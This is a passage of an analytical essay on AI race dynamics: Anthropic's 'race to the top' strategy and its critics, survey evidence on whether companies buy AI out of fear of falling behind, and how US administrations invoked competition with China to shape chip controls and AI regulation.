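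In May 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* already raised the possibility of an agreed limit on how much frontier AI could improve each year. Tech Trenches points out that three and a half years later, OpenAI's proposal still has no numerical threshold, timetable or enforcement body.

Some critics doubt that the companies want a binding rule. In June 2026 Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI that would require all the leading developers to take part. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he didn't believe this was a genuine call to slow down (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). A company that expects another developer to refuse can support such a mechanism with little risk of having to slow down itself.

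Lobbying is a better test of sincerity, and Anthropic's record is mixed. In October, Politico reported on a draft bill the company had been promoting in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, the bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Six weeks later, Amodei wanted the authorities to be able to block the training and release of models that lacked adequate safeguards. The company may have changed its mind, or it may ask for less in private than in public. The next bill it supports should make this clearer.

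Amodei still opposes a complete stop, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues, however, that a slowdown would shrink the US lead less than many people assume. Lifland would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. He would resume research only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and even then slowly.

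### Must a careful company be in front?

A company that worries about AI safety could choose not to build AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) defends Anthropic's decision to build it with what he calls a "race to the top". He uses the phrase to mean showing that responsible practices are possible and pressing other companies to adopt them, rather than building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

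Amodei's main example is recruitment. Many people have joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates do, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar influence.

Amodei acknowledges "a real tension" in this strategy. A leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall, but admits the company has made many mistakes.

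*The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the Center for AI Safety organised in November 2026, rejects this defence. Its signatories include people who want AI development to slow down and people who want it to go faster. They accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees. One signatory, the physicist Max Tegmark, says in The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) that the company is "driving the race".

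The statement is too short to give evidence that AI would be developing more slowly without Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz suggests that the company may speed up development because its race to the top encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety. He also notes Amodei's admission that a company can set an example without being in the lead, though less powerfully. This weakens the argument for staying in front.

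The disagreement depends on how much a careful company speeds up its rivals. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post imagines a company that thinks AI has an 80 percent chance of going well if the company builds it quickly itself, and 60 percent if somebody else does. Stopping alone then looks like a mistake. If the company has, say, an even chance of finishing first, staying in the race raises the overall chance from 60 percent to 70.

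These numbers hold only if the company's presence doesn't make everyone hurry. Suppose instead that the extra competition leaves less time for safety and lowers the chance of success by 15 percentage points, whoever finishes first. The overall chance is then 55 percent if the company stays in the race, and leaving would be safer. Staying and leaving would be equally safe if the drop were 10 points. Nobody knows the real figures, and a company's leaders may easily overestimate how much safer AI is in their hands.

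Nate Soares, who signed the statement and heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writes as So8res (2026) in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*. He isn't sure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone on the grounds that others would build it less safely, but he is confident that anyone who does so has a duty to do everything possible to change the situation. By that standard, Anthropic should be judged on how hard it works for a rule that would also bind its competitors, and its draft bill counts against it.

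Some evidence supports Amodei's claim that companies copy good examples. In September Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators roughly the same access as its employees, and OpenAI then made the same commitment. Mowshowitz reports that neither has fully kept it, partly because they want to protect their trade secrets.

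## Companies that buy AI: how much spending comes from fear

Managers at companies that only buy AI may fear losing customers to competitors that use it better, even though their companies aren't racing to build AGI. Whether that fear is justified matters because the spending is large. According to BCG's *As AI Investments Surge, CEOs Take the Lead* (2026), companies planned to raise their AI spending from about 0.8 percent of revenue in 2025 to 1.7 percent in 2026.

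Spending on AI is fear-led if a company buys mainly because it worries about falling behind, and value-led if it expects a benefit it can name. Many purchases are partly both, so the useful test is whether the company would still have bought if it had heard nothing about its competitors.

### What chief executives say

Most figures on this fear come from companies that sell AI or advice about it. BCG is a consultancy that also builds AI systems, and IBM (2025) sells software and consulting. Cisco, which published *How CEOs see AI in 2026*, makes network equipment. Dataiku, which published *78% of CEOs Say AI Could Cost Them Their Job* (2026), makes software that other companies use to manage their AI systems.

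| Sponsor | Chief executives surveyed | What they answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCG | 640 in 16 markets, published January 2026 | Which statement best reflects how they feel about investing in AI | 3% (India) to 26% (UK) chose "pressured to act or risk falling behind" |
| IBM | 2,000 in 33 countries, February to April 2025 | Whether the risk of falling behind drives investment in some technologies before their value is clear | 64% said yes |
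| Cisco | 2,500 in 23 countries, January 2026 | Whether they fear the business is missing opportunities through lack of investment | 65% said yes |
| Dataiku | 900 in 8 countries, February to March 2026 | Whether over-investing or under-investing worries them more | 35% said under-investing |

BCG's question is the only one that makes people choose between fear and value, because its possible answers included both pressure and confidence that AI would pay off. In the United States, 23 percent chose pressure and 52 percent chose confidence, compared with 8 and 73 percent in Greater China. BCG describes this as a divide between a pressured West and a confident East, but Japan (20 percent) reported slightly more pressure than continental Europe (19 percent). The samples are also small, averaging 40 chief executives per market, so India's 3 percent may be only one or two people.

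Each person could give only one answer, so a chief executive who felt both confident and pressured had to leave one out. BCG's figures are therefore closer to the share of chief executives for whom pressure matters most than to the share who feel any pressure.

IBM's question has the opposite problem, because it was about "some technologies" rather than AI in particular, and a company that bought one chatbot in a panic but chose everything else carefully could still answer yes. *Most AI Spending Is Driven by FOMO* (Mousicos, 2025) draws a much stronger conclusion from the 64 percent than the figure can support. In the same IBM survey, only 37 percent thought it was better to be "fast and wrong" than "right and slow" when adopting technology.

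Countries even rank differently on the two questions. In IBM's *Indian CEOs Double Down on AI Investments to Drive Long Term Innovation*, 69 percent of Indian chief executives said that the risk of falling behind drove some early investment. IBM's British office reported 62 percent for the UK and Ireland. On BCG's question, British chief executives were more than eight times as likely as Indian ones to choose pressure. The surveys took place at different times, but Indian executives are unlikely to have lost nearly all their fear within a year.

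Cisco and Dataiku ran surveys within weeks of each other that seem to have found opposite results. Nearly two-thirds of the chief executives Cisco surveyed feared they were investing too little, while 65 percent of those Dataiku surveyed worried more about investing too much. Dataiku's question linked over-investing to a market full of competing suppliers with no clear leader, which may have reminded respondents of contracts they regretted. An executive can also have both fears, worrying that the company has bought the wrong tools and not enough of the right ones. Anna Tavis, who teaches human capital management at New York University, says in HRD's *Most CEOs fear underinvesting in AI. Here's what they're missing* that "underinvesting" could mean buying too few tools or doing too little to help staff change how they work.

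In an announcement reproduced in MENews247's *CEOs’ AI optimism hits new high*, Cisco says the share of CEOs worried about underinvestment rose from 53 percent in 2025 to 65 percent in 2026. But the 53 percent in Cisco's *CEOs Embrace AI, But Knowledge Gaps Threaten Strategic Decisions and Growth* (2025) were worried that investing too little in *technology* was eroding their competitive advantage. In the same survey, two-thirds worried about the opportunity costs of not investing more in technology. That sounds more like the 2026 question, and if it is the right comparison, the fear didn't grow.

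A survey's sponsor chooses the questions, of which IBM asked more than 150, and decides which results to publicise. The sponsors' interests don't make the answers false, but the priorities they report tend to match what they sell. The chief executives in Cisco's survey put better infrastructure first, and those in Dataiku's put governance first. The IBM Institute for Business Value's *5 mindshifts to supercharge business growth* (2025) has a chapter called "Ignore the FOMO, lean into ROI" (return on investment), but in its foreword IBM's vice chairman writes that leaders who aren't using AI have decided "not to compete".

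Chief executives also have personal reasons to buy. Half of those in BCG's survey thought their job stability depended on getting AI right by 2026. Apotheker adds in *CEOs are all in on AI but anxieties remain* that more than half of the other executives thought the chief executive or board should resign if a poor AI strategy cost the company market share. A chief executive who expects more blame for missing AI than for wasting money on it may buy too much, for the same reason that Eli copied Dana's investment. Fear can also slow adoption. Sixty percent of the chief executives told BCG they had deliberately slowed AI projects because of possible errors and malfunctions.

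Together, the surveys suggest that fear influences some purchases at most large companies, but is the main motive for no more than about a quarter of chief executives in any region BCG covered. The surveys count people rather than money, so they don't show how much spending comes from fear.

### Can most companies be behind?

Dataiku also found that 56 percent of chief executives thought competitors had stronger AI strategies. They may be right if they are comparing themselves with the leading companies. If they are comparing themselves with the average competitor, some are probably misjudging their position, since most companies can't be worse than average.

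In the previous year's survey, Dataiku (2025) reported that 54 percent thought "a competitor" already had a superior strategy. In an industry of ten companies with strategies of different quality, nine could truthfully say this, so 54 percent is, if anything, surprisingly low. The 2026 announcement refers to "competitors" in the plural. If people took this to mean most of their competitors, only about half of the companies in an industry could be right, and 56 percent would be slightly too many. Even then, all 56 percent could be right, because many of the 900 companies' competitors weren't in the survey and might be ahead.

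The figure therefore shows that many chief executives feel behind, but not that they are wrong. To find out, a researcher would have to ask them how they compare with named competitors, then check their answers against something measurable. For insurers, this could be how long each company takes to settle a claim. Hill and Stein could make this kind of comparison for structural biologists because they had an archive to check against, but there is no equivalent for companies.

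More worryingly, 64 percent of the chief executives IBM surveyed said they would have to take more risk than their competitors to keep a competitive advantage. If competitors all act on this belief, they all take more risk and none gains an advantage.

### How many companies use AI

How far behind a company feels also depends on which adoption figure its managers have read. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that 88 percent of organisations used AI in at least one part of their business in 2025. The US Census Bureau's figure for American businesses at the end of that year was 18 percent.

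*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) explains how official surveys can differ almost as much. The Census Bureau counts every business equally, and about 57 percent of American firms have fewer than five employees. A Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey gives more weight to firms with more staff, and finds that 78 percent of the workforce is at a firm that uses AI. In a third survey, of workers, 41 percent say they use generative AI for work. Allen, an economic researcher at the Federal Reserve, adds that senior leaders may now feel pressure to report using AI, which could push up figures based on their answers.

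The wording of survey questions also affects measured AI use. Until the autumn of 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services". By that definition, use rose from 4.6 percent at the start of 2024 to 10 percent in September 2025, according to Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank. In November the bureau started asking about use in any business function, and the figure jumped to about 18 percent. A manager who didn't know the question had changed would think adoption had nearly doubled in a few months.

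Under the new question, the share of U.S. firms using AI stayed between 17 and 20 percent from December 2025 to early May 2026, and between 20 and 23 percent expected to use it within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Adoption is growing steadily, without a rush. A restaurant with six employees and no AI is like the large majority of American firms, but a big bank without AI would be unusual.

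Companies that have AI don't necessarily use it much, either. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026, mostly through central banks. Sixty-nine percent of the firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. These data are better than those from most business surveys because the American and British panels don't pay participants, and their organisers verify participants' identities by telephone. In paid online surveys of groups such as executives, as many as 80 percent of respondents can be impostors.

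### What the spending has brought so far

In the autumn of 2025, the accounting and consulting firm PwC asked 4,454 chief executives in 95 countries how AI had affected their company's revenue and costs over the previous 12 months. *Leading through uncertainty in the age of AI* reports that 56 percent had seen neither higher revenue nor lower costs, and only 12 percent had seen both. The 56 percent includes companies where neither changed (42 percent of the total) and companies whose costs rose with no change in revenue (12 percent of the total).

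AI may still have paid for itself at some of those companies. Search Engine Journal's *56% Of CEOs Report No Revenue Gains From AI* points out that PwC counted only changes of 2 percent or more. A company with $1 billion in revenue and $900 million in costs might spend 0.8 percent of its revenue, or $8 million, on AI. If AI cut the company's costs by 1 percent after paying for itself, the company would gain $9 million, more than it spent on AI, but PwC would still record no change.

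Surveys that measure success differently get very different results. The chief executives IBM surveyed said that only 25 percent of their AI initiatives had delivered the expected return. EY, another accounting firm, surveyed 1,200 executives, and just 3 percent said their AI initiatives had fallen short of targets, according to BusinessWorld's *For CEOs this 2026* (2026). A company can meet a target, such as giving every employee a chatbot, without making money.

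The central-bank surveys support the more cautious view. Eighty-nine percent of executives said AI had not affected sales per employee over the past three years, and more than 90 percent said it had not affected the number of jobs. If AI had already given many companies a large advantage, more of these executives should have noticed it in their own firms. But much of that period came before the best current AI tools, so the results are weak evidence of what a purchase today will achieve.

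Detailed studies of particular companies are more encouraging. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026) reviews several of them. Chen and Stratton used records of 200 million work events to study companies that adopted the programming assistants GitHub Copilot and Cursor, and found that productivity rose moderately with no loss of quality. Aghion and colleagues found that French firms using AI between 2018 and 2020 had higher sales and employment, though the effect depended on the use, and was positive for computer security but slightly negative for administration. Babina and colleagues found that American firms that invested in AI between 2010 and 2018 grew faster, mainly by developing new products, and that the growth was concentrated among larger firms.

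These results are evidence that some companies can gain from buying AI, and perhaps that others could lose by not buying it. But healthy, growing companies may also be the ones that can afford AI, and most of the evidence on growth predates ChatGPT.

### Does competition make companies buy?

If companies bought AI only out of fear, one would expect their purchases to have little to do with how well they could use it. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) tests something close to this, using the dates on which public companies first bought OpenAI's enterprise product. Companies were more likely to buy if they had invested more per employee in things that help make AI useful, such as software, research and the organisation itself. This fits with companies buying AI for its value. But when the researchers left out technology companies and others that do a lot of research, only the link with research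 spending remained statistically significant, so the evidence is weaker for the banks, retailers and manufacturers that make up much of the economy.

*Dynamic Capabilities for AI-Enabled Exploration* (2026) hypothesises that under acute competitive pressure, companies with the money and skills to use AI start experimenting at once, when they would normally study their market first and then decide what to try. This could plausibly explain hasty spending, but a company might behave this way because it is losing customers or because a conference speech frightened its managers. A study that relies on managers' own ratings of the pressure can't distinguish between these causes.

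Competition can also push everyone to use more AI than is good for them, even when no one visibly falls behind. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) shows this with a payoff formula. Someone who produces *y* when the average is *ȳ* receives *y* − *χ* × max(0, *ȳ* − *y*), where *χ* (chi) measures how heavily the market penalizes below-average output. Suppose, with invented numbers, that everyone produces 100 without AI. AI raises output to 104 but later does harm equal to 5 units of output, such as lost skills, and *χ* is 0.5.

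If no other company uses AI, adopting it brings 104 − 5 = 99, which is less than the 100 from not adopting, so there's no reason to start. If every other company uses it, holding out brings 100 − 0.5 × 4 = 98, so adopting is better. Every company then ends up with 99 instead of 100. Because they all produce the same amount, none incurs the penalty for producing less, and an outsider looking for companies harmed by being slow would find none, even though the pressure to adopt was real. This is only a model, but it means that a lack of visible losers doesn't prove that the fear is groundless.

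### Signs in a company's own records

A company's records are better evidence of why it bought AI than a survey answer, because managers created many of them before they knew how the project would turn out, although no single record is enough to establish the reason.

| Record | Suggests fear | Suggests value | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of orders | Soon after a direct competitor's announcement | After a successful trial or a fall in price | A new AI model may prompt both companies to buy |
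| Reason given for the purchase | Names competitors but no task | Names a task and what it costs now | Staff may write the reasons after the decision |
| Pilot projects | No starting measurement, target or end date | All three set in advance | Some benefits are hard to measure |
| Cancellations | Weak projects continue for years | Projects that miss their targets stop | A change in the law can end a good project |
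| Licences | Many bought, few used | Purchases grow with use | Staff may need time to learn |

The timing of orders is the most promising evidence of fear for researchers to study, because competitors make announcements on different dates. Researchers could check whether companies order more AI after a direct competitor's announcement than after one by a similar company in another industry. A new AI model should affect orders in both cases, while fear of a competitor should affect them mainly in the first. To separate fear from real pressure, researchers would also need to check whether the competitor had cut its prices or taken customers.

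The existing evidence about pilots conflicts. In IBM's survey, 68 percent of chief executives said their organisation had clear metrics for the return on innovation. In Cisco's separate index of companies' readiness for AI, only a third had defined metrics for AI's impact and also measured the effect of their AI training. Chief executives may overestimate how much their companies measure, but the two questions also differ. Some projects may not need a measure of success because they are for show. In Dataiku's 2025 survey, chief executives suspected this of 35 percent of AI initiatives, although that figure is a guess about motives.

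A high cancellation rate could mean that a company bought AI carelessly or that it tried many ideas cheaply and dropped the bad ones, while a low rate could mean that the projects work or that nobody wants to admit they don't. It matters more whether the company stopped projects for reasons it had set in advance. Only about one in four chief executives in PwC's survey said that their company had, to a large extent, routine processes for stopping weak research and development projects. In Dataiku's 2025 survey, 32 percent had cancelled or abandoned AI projects because of uncertainty about regulation, which is little evidence of why they started them.

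Regret is another imperfect sign of fear-driven spending. Dataiku (2026) found that 74 percent of chief information officers regretted at least one major choice of AI supplier or platform in the previous 18 months. They may have chosen in haste, or the market may have changed so quickly that a sensible choice looked outdated a year later. Dataiku also benefits if customers are unhappy with its competitors.

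### Spending in order to learn

Executives who keep paying for AI without a visible return can reasonably argue that a company has to use AI to learn to use it well. Training staff, organising data and changing how people work also cost money long before they bring any in. AI News (2026) similarly attributes the small effects in the central-bank surveys to early deployment rather than a failure of the technology. On this argument, patience rather than panic explains BCG's finding that only 6 percent of companies would cut their AI investment if it didn't pay off within a year.

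Executives in the central-bank surveys expect larger effects soon. On average, they predict AI will raise productivity at their firms by 1.4 percent over the next three years, and those in the United States predict 2.25 percent. Chief executives also seem to be learning more about AI. Carey (2026), in *CEOs Bullish on AI But Fear They’re Falling Behind, Cisco Research Finds*, reports that the share who said their own understanding of AI had held them back in the boardroom fell from 74 to 47 percent in a year.

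But a forecast by people who have already spent the money is weak evidence that it was well spent. A chief executive can also learn a lot about AI from a cheap subscription. The argument doesn't justify every kind of spending either. A company that didn't record how long a task took before it introduced AI will struggle to learn whether AI made the task faster. What the company does learn may lose value quickly if next year's tools need different skills. It may also learn almost as much from a trial in one department as from buying licences for the whole company.

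If early spending on AI teaches companies something useful, a company's third AI project should cost less or work better than its first. Companies that started early should also get more out of a new tool than similar companies that start using it later. In IBM's survey, 85 percent of chief executives expected a positive return by 2027 from their large-scale AI projects for efficiency and cost savings, a forecast that can be checked against the results.

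## How governments took up the race story and what it was used for

A government that fears being left behind in AI can change the law for everyone, whereas a chief executive who buys AI out of the same fear mostly risks the company's money. Since 2017, American companies and politicians have warned of losing to China when arguing for military contracts, chip export controls, new data centres and looser copyright rules, and against safety laws.

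*When the chips are down* (2026), a research paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces the history of this argument. Liu also wrote the Transformer article based on it, and Hashim edits Transformer. Liu concludes that technology companies have overstated the race. She also discloses that Transformer's main funder, now called Coefficient Giving, funded two think tanks that appear to have influenced the Biden administration's thinking on China. Much of the history consists of public statements and decisions, which readers can accept without accepting her interpretation.

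### From China's 2017 plan to the chip controls

In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. American defence and technology circles noticed at once. Booz Allen, a consultancy and defence contractor, and the think tank CSIS published a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* that ranked the new contest level with the space race or above it. The *New Yorker* later reported that Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in the same year that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official eventually concluded that this was a sales pitch.

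In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg made the race argument to senators who were questioning him about the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, its companies would fall behind Chinese competitors working under different rules. Two years earlier, he had been trying to win over the Chinese government. Other companies picked up the argument, and the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology firms, says that industry and national security figures now use it against antitrust and privacy rules.

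Defence suppliers that wanted contracts warned of competition from China and Russia. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Alex Karp of Palantir, which sells software to armed forces, said that either America would own AI or China and Russia would. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. This doesn't prove that the warnings won the contracts, because the Pentagon may have wanted the software anyway.

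In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that the United States was not prepared enough to compete with China. It asked for five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, more federal research money, closer ties between the military and commercial suppliers, and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. Many of its members came from the industry that would receive the money. Some of its staff later shaped policy. *WIRED* traced the key work on the later export controls to a small group that included Jason Matheny, who had worked at the commission.

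The Biden administration introduced those controls in October 2022, restricting China's access to advanced chips, the equipment for making them and related technical support. Earlier restrictions had targeted particular firms, while these targeted the compute behind frontier AI, a change that *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) calls decisive. The government tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. A later licence requirement on the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market, left the company with a multibillion-dollar charge for unsold stock.

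Lobbying explains this step less well than the earlier ones, because the controls cost a powerful American industry a large market. Biden's aides also seem to have believed what they said. In January 2025, Axios reporters wrote that senior officials had been unusually blunt in private. The officials mentioned misinformation and job losses, but said they calculated every move to keep China from getting there first (*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* reprints the passage). Officials speaking on background know they may be quoted anonymously, but the passage and the cost of the controls together are good evidence that they were sincere. The passage is weaker evidence that officials were thinking about AGI in 2022, because the controls came a month before ChatGPT, and Liu reports that the administration's concern about AGI grew mainly after ChatGPT's release.

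### A safety bill and a Manhattan Project

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill because it would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, but his published reasons objected instead that it covered models because they were large and expensive, whether or not anyone used them for something risky. The veto therefore doesn't show that the argument about China persuaded him.

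Two months later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first, as Rendall and colleagues recount. Altman had warned about a Chinese project of that kind seven years earlier. In 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China that they saw no sign that China had made a major investment in such a project.

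The next administration preferred to help private companies build faster. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. DeepSeek released R1 the same day. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said the model proved Trump right, because the order had held American companies back without regard to whether China would hold back its own.

In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which supporters said the country needed to beat China. The ban did not become law. OpenAI had already sent the White House its suggestions for a national plan, in which it mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every policy proposal, including one to loosen copyright restrictions on training data. Using China to justify every proposal does not help the government decide which ones matter.

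The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, opens by saying that the country is in a race for global dominance in AI. The plan proposed removing regulatory barriers, speeding up data centre construction, discouraging state AI laws and buying more AI for the government, especially the military. It also made exports a measure of success, since Sacks defined winning as a world that runs on American technology. In November, Trump was still asking for a single federal standard to replace state rules, and warned that China could "easily catch" up without one, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Thinks China Can Beat US in the AI Race* (2025).

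### The order that Trump postponed and then signed

On May 21, 2026, Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, prompted by fears that models such as Anthropic's Mythos would enable much more capable cyberattacks. Most of the draft concerned the government's own defences. One section created a voluntary process for developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before release. The draft explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, describe the draft as about as modest as a federal measure on frontier AI could be.

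The White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the invited executives were already on their way. Trump told reporters that the order might get in the way of America's lead over China. But a source told Axios that the main reason was that the president "just hates regulation" (*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026). Sacks, Zuckerberg and Elon Musk had spoken to Trump since the previous evening. Sacks reportedly passed on an industry worry that voluntary review would turn into licensing in practice, slow American companies and hand China the lead. Industry advocates also feared that slower releases would reduce profits, according to a Reuters report in The Standard (*Trump postpones AI executive order, cites need to compete with China*, 2026).

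Trump signed the order on June 2, twelve days after it was postponed. Pompilio (2026) notes in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* that the text was nearly identical to the leaked draft. The lobbying firm BGR Group (2026) identifies two notable changes: the access period fell from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14, and the Secretary of Commerce joined the officials who design the process.

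The White House's final text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), still says that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, calls the order a fundamental shift from the previous hands-off approach. That fairly describes what the government now worries about, but the order doesn't require companies to do anything.

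The argument about China did not stop the government from reviewing models, but it may have helped to cut the maximum review time by two-thirds between the two versions. A longer review has drawbacks. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who support the order, accept that a company taking part would release its model later than one that stayed out. They also cite Neil Chilson, a policy expert at the Abundance Institute, who noted that companies had recently released six models within three months, which could be more than the government's testers can handle. But research can continue during a review, as it did during Anthropic's delays, so 30 days of access need not put American research 30 days behind.

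### Trump's statements in autumn 2026

On September 12, Amodei called on the industry to slow down. Asked about it the next day by reporters at his golf resort in Ireland, Trump said that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there, and blamed the warnings on "negative forces". House Speaker Mike Johnson accepted the need for some safety measures but didn't want to lose the country's edge, according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Johnson also told CNN that the country would lose the race if Congress rushed to regulate. On September 14, Trump wrote that AI needed no guardrail except a strong and smart president, and that only China was happy about the "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres.

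In the 2013 race model, a larger lead lets the leader take more precautions, but Trump used the US lead as a reason to take fewer. That could make sense if the lead were very small, but he boasted about it, which would be strange for a very small lead.

After Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, Trump said that he didn't want to work with Xi on regulating AI because doing so would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese competitors. The Ukrainian outlet Babel, citing Reuters in *Трамп заявив, що не хоче співпрацювати з Китаєм у регулюванні ШІ*, adds that Xi had apparently argued for more active regulation, while Trump insisted that Xi had agreed to leave things as they were. If Xi did ask for more regulation, he may have been sincere or hoped to slow down the country in the lead. Talks about inspections could have helped show which was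 true.

Trump's tone softened after Democrats won the November midterm elections. He told CBS, "I don't mind guardrails", but rejected any that would leave the country in "a deep second position" behind China (The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*). In the same interview he claimed that China has no guardrails, according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. His Action Plan contradicts this, since it criticizes political censorship in Chinese AI models that is meant to satisfy Chinese regulators.

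On November 19, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but that his government opposed "globalist regulation" of it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026).

### One story, opposite policies

People have used the same rivalry to argue for opposite policies, and have also reached the same policy from opposite claims about China.

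| Question | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Should Chinese companies get advanced American chips? | No, because China could reach AGI first (Biden officials, Anthropic) | Yes, because otherwise China will build its own (Nvidia, Sacks) |
| Does China regulate AI? | Yes, so strict American rules would copy an authoritarian state (a chief executive at a Senate hearing) | No, so strict American rules would hand China the lead (Trump) |

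*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of hearings held in 2023 and 2024, includes Senate testimony from Rijul Gupta, who runs the company DeepMedia. He told senators that something had to be done about AI but warned them against adopting the kind of regulations China has.

The reversal on chips could reflect a sincere disagreement between Biden's officials and Trump's about how soon AGI will arrive. Someone who thinks AGI is near and that the first country to reach it will dominate the others has good reason to deny China chips. Liu points out that this reasoning weakens if AGI is far off, as several of Trump's advisers think it is. In that case, a country might gain more by making the world depend on its products.

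However, the companies' positions also match their commercial interests. Nvidia, which calls the controls misguided, makes money from selling chips. Anthropic wants tighter controls, which would hinder its Chinese competitors. Phenomenal World (2025) attributes part of the policy change to American technology businesses that had reached the limits of what they could earn under the controls. In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip, which is more powerful than the H20, to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking a quarter of the revenue. The government would probably not give up part of its lead for a share of chip sales if it expected a lead of a few months to decide the century.

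Governments probably often use the race story to justify choices they have already made because of other beliefs or interests. "We must beat China" doesn't settle whether to sell chips. An official who gives it as a reason still has to explain what the prize is, when someone will win it and how the policy helps.

### Interest and sincerity

People can sincerely believe something they stand to gain from. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner warned in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that the free world's survival was at stake, then started a hedge fund. It now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion, mostly invested in energy, chips and data centres. Someone trying to profit from the alarm might make these investments, but so would someone who really expected a race to AGI.

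People's statements are more informative when the race argument no longer suits them. In May, Sacks reportedly worried that even voluntary review could hand China the lead. In September, after Amodei and Altman called for a slower pace, he told them to "go ahead" and stop pretending to need permission, and said he would support their decision if their unreleased models were frightening enough, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). If he thought any slowdown would lose the race, he should have tried to dissuade them. His statements are more consistent if he mainly objects to government control, though he may also have concluded that some models are dangerous enough to justify losing the lead.

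Biden's aides do better on such a test, since they put beating China first even in private and accepted the cost to American chipmakers. In other cases, outsiders can't tell conviction from self-interest, and the two may not even be separate. An executive who has told investors for years that the country must win may no longer notice that the claim is useful.

Kerry McInerney, a researcher at Cambridge, argued in 2024 that the story also draws on older racial ideas. McInerney says it revives the "yellow peril", the Western fear of domination by Asian people, and presents the rivalry as a clash of civilisations. This could help explain why claims about what "China" wants meet so little resistance. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, similarly asks Americans to see China as a plural society with competing interests, not a single adversary. The criticism doesn't apply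 equally to everyone who worries about China. Karp named Russia too, and an objection to how a government uses surveillance or military force can be about that government alone. McInerney's argument is about how people describe the rivalry, so it can't settle whether a Chinese lead would do harm.

### How much the case for the race supports

The rivalry between the United States and China would matter even if AI companies had never talked about a race. China's government announced in 2017 that it meant to lead in AI. AI can also be useful in war long before anyone builds AGI, and an army that adopts it sooner may gain an advantage even if nobody ever wins the race outright. Alvin Graylin, a fellow at the Asia Society, argues in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that Washington has misdiagnosed the race, but he accepts that the competition is real and the strategic concerns are genuine.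 A Lawfare essay that rejects the race framing also accepts that American superiority can be beneficial at the margin.

Supporters of the race view have a good argument against relying on treaties. A July paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) says that American courts would enforce an agreement at home, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that nobody obeyed it in China. China trails in frontier models and the hardware to run them, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down while it tried to speed up. This is a serious objection to a pact without inspections, but a much weaker one to an American rule that makes companies test their own models, because that rule doesn't depend on trusting China.

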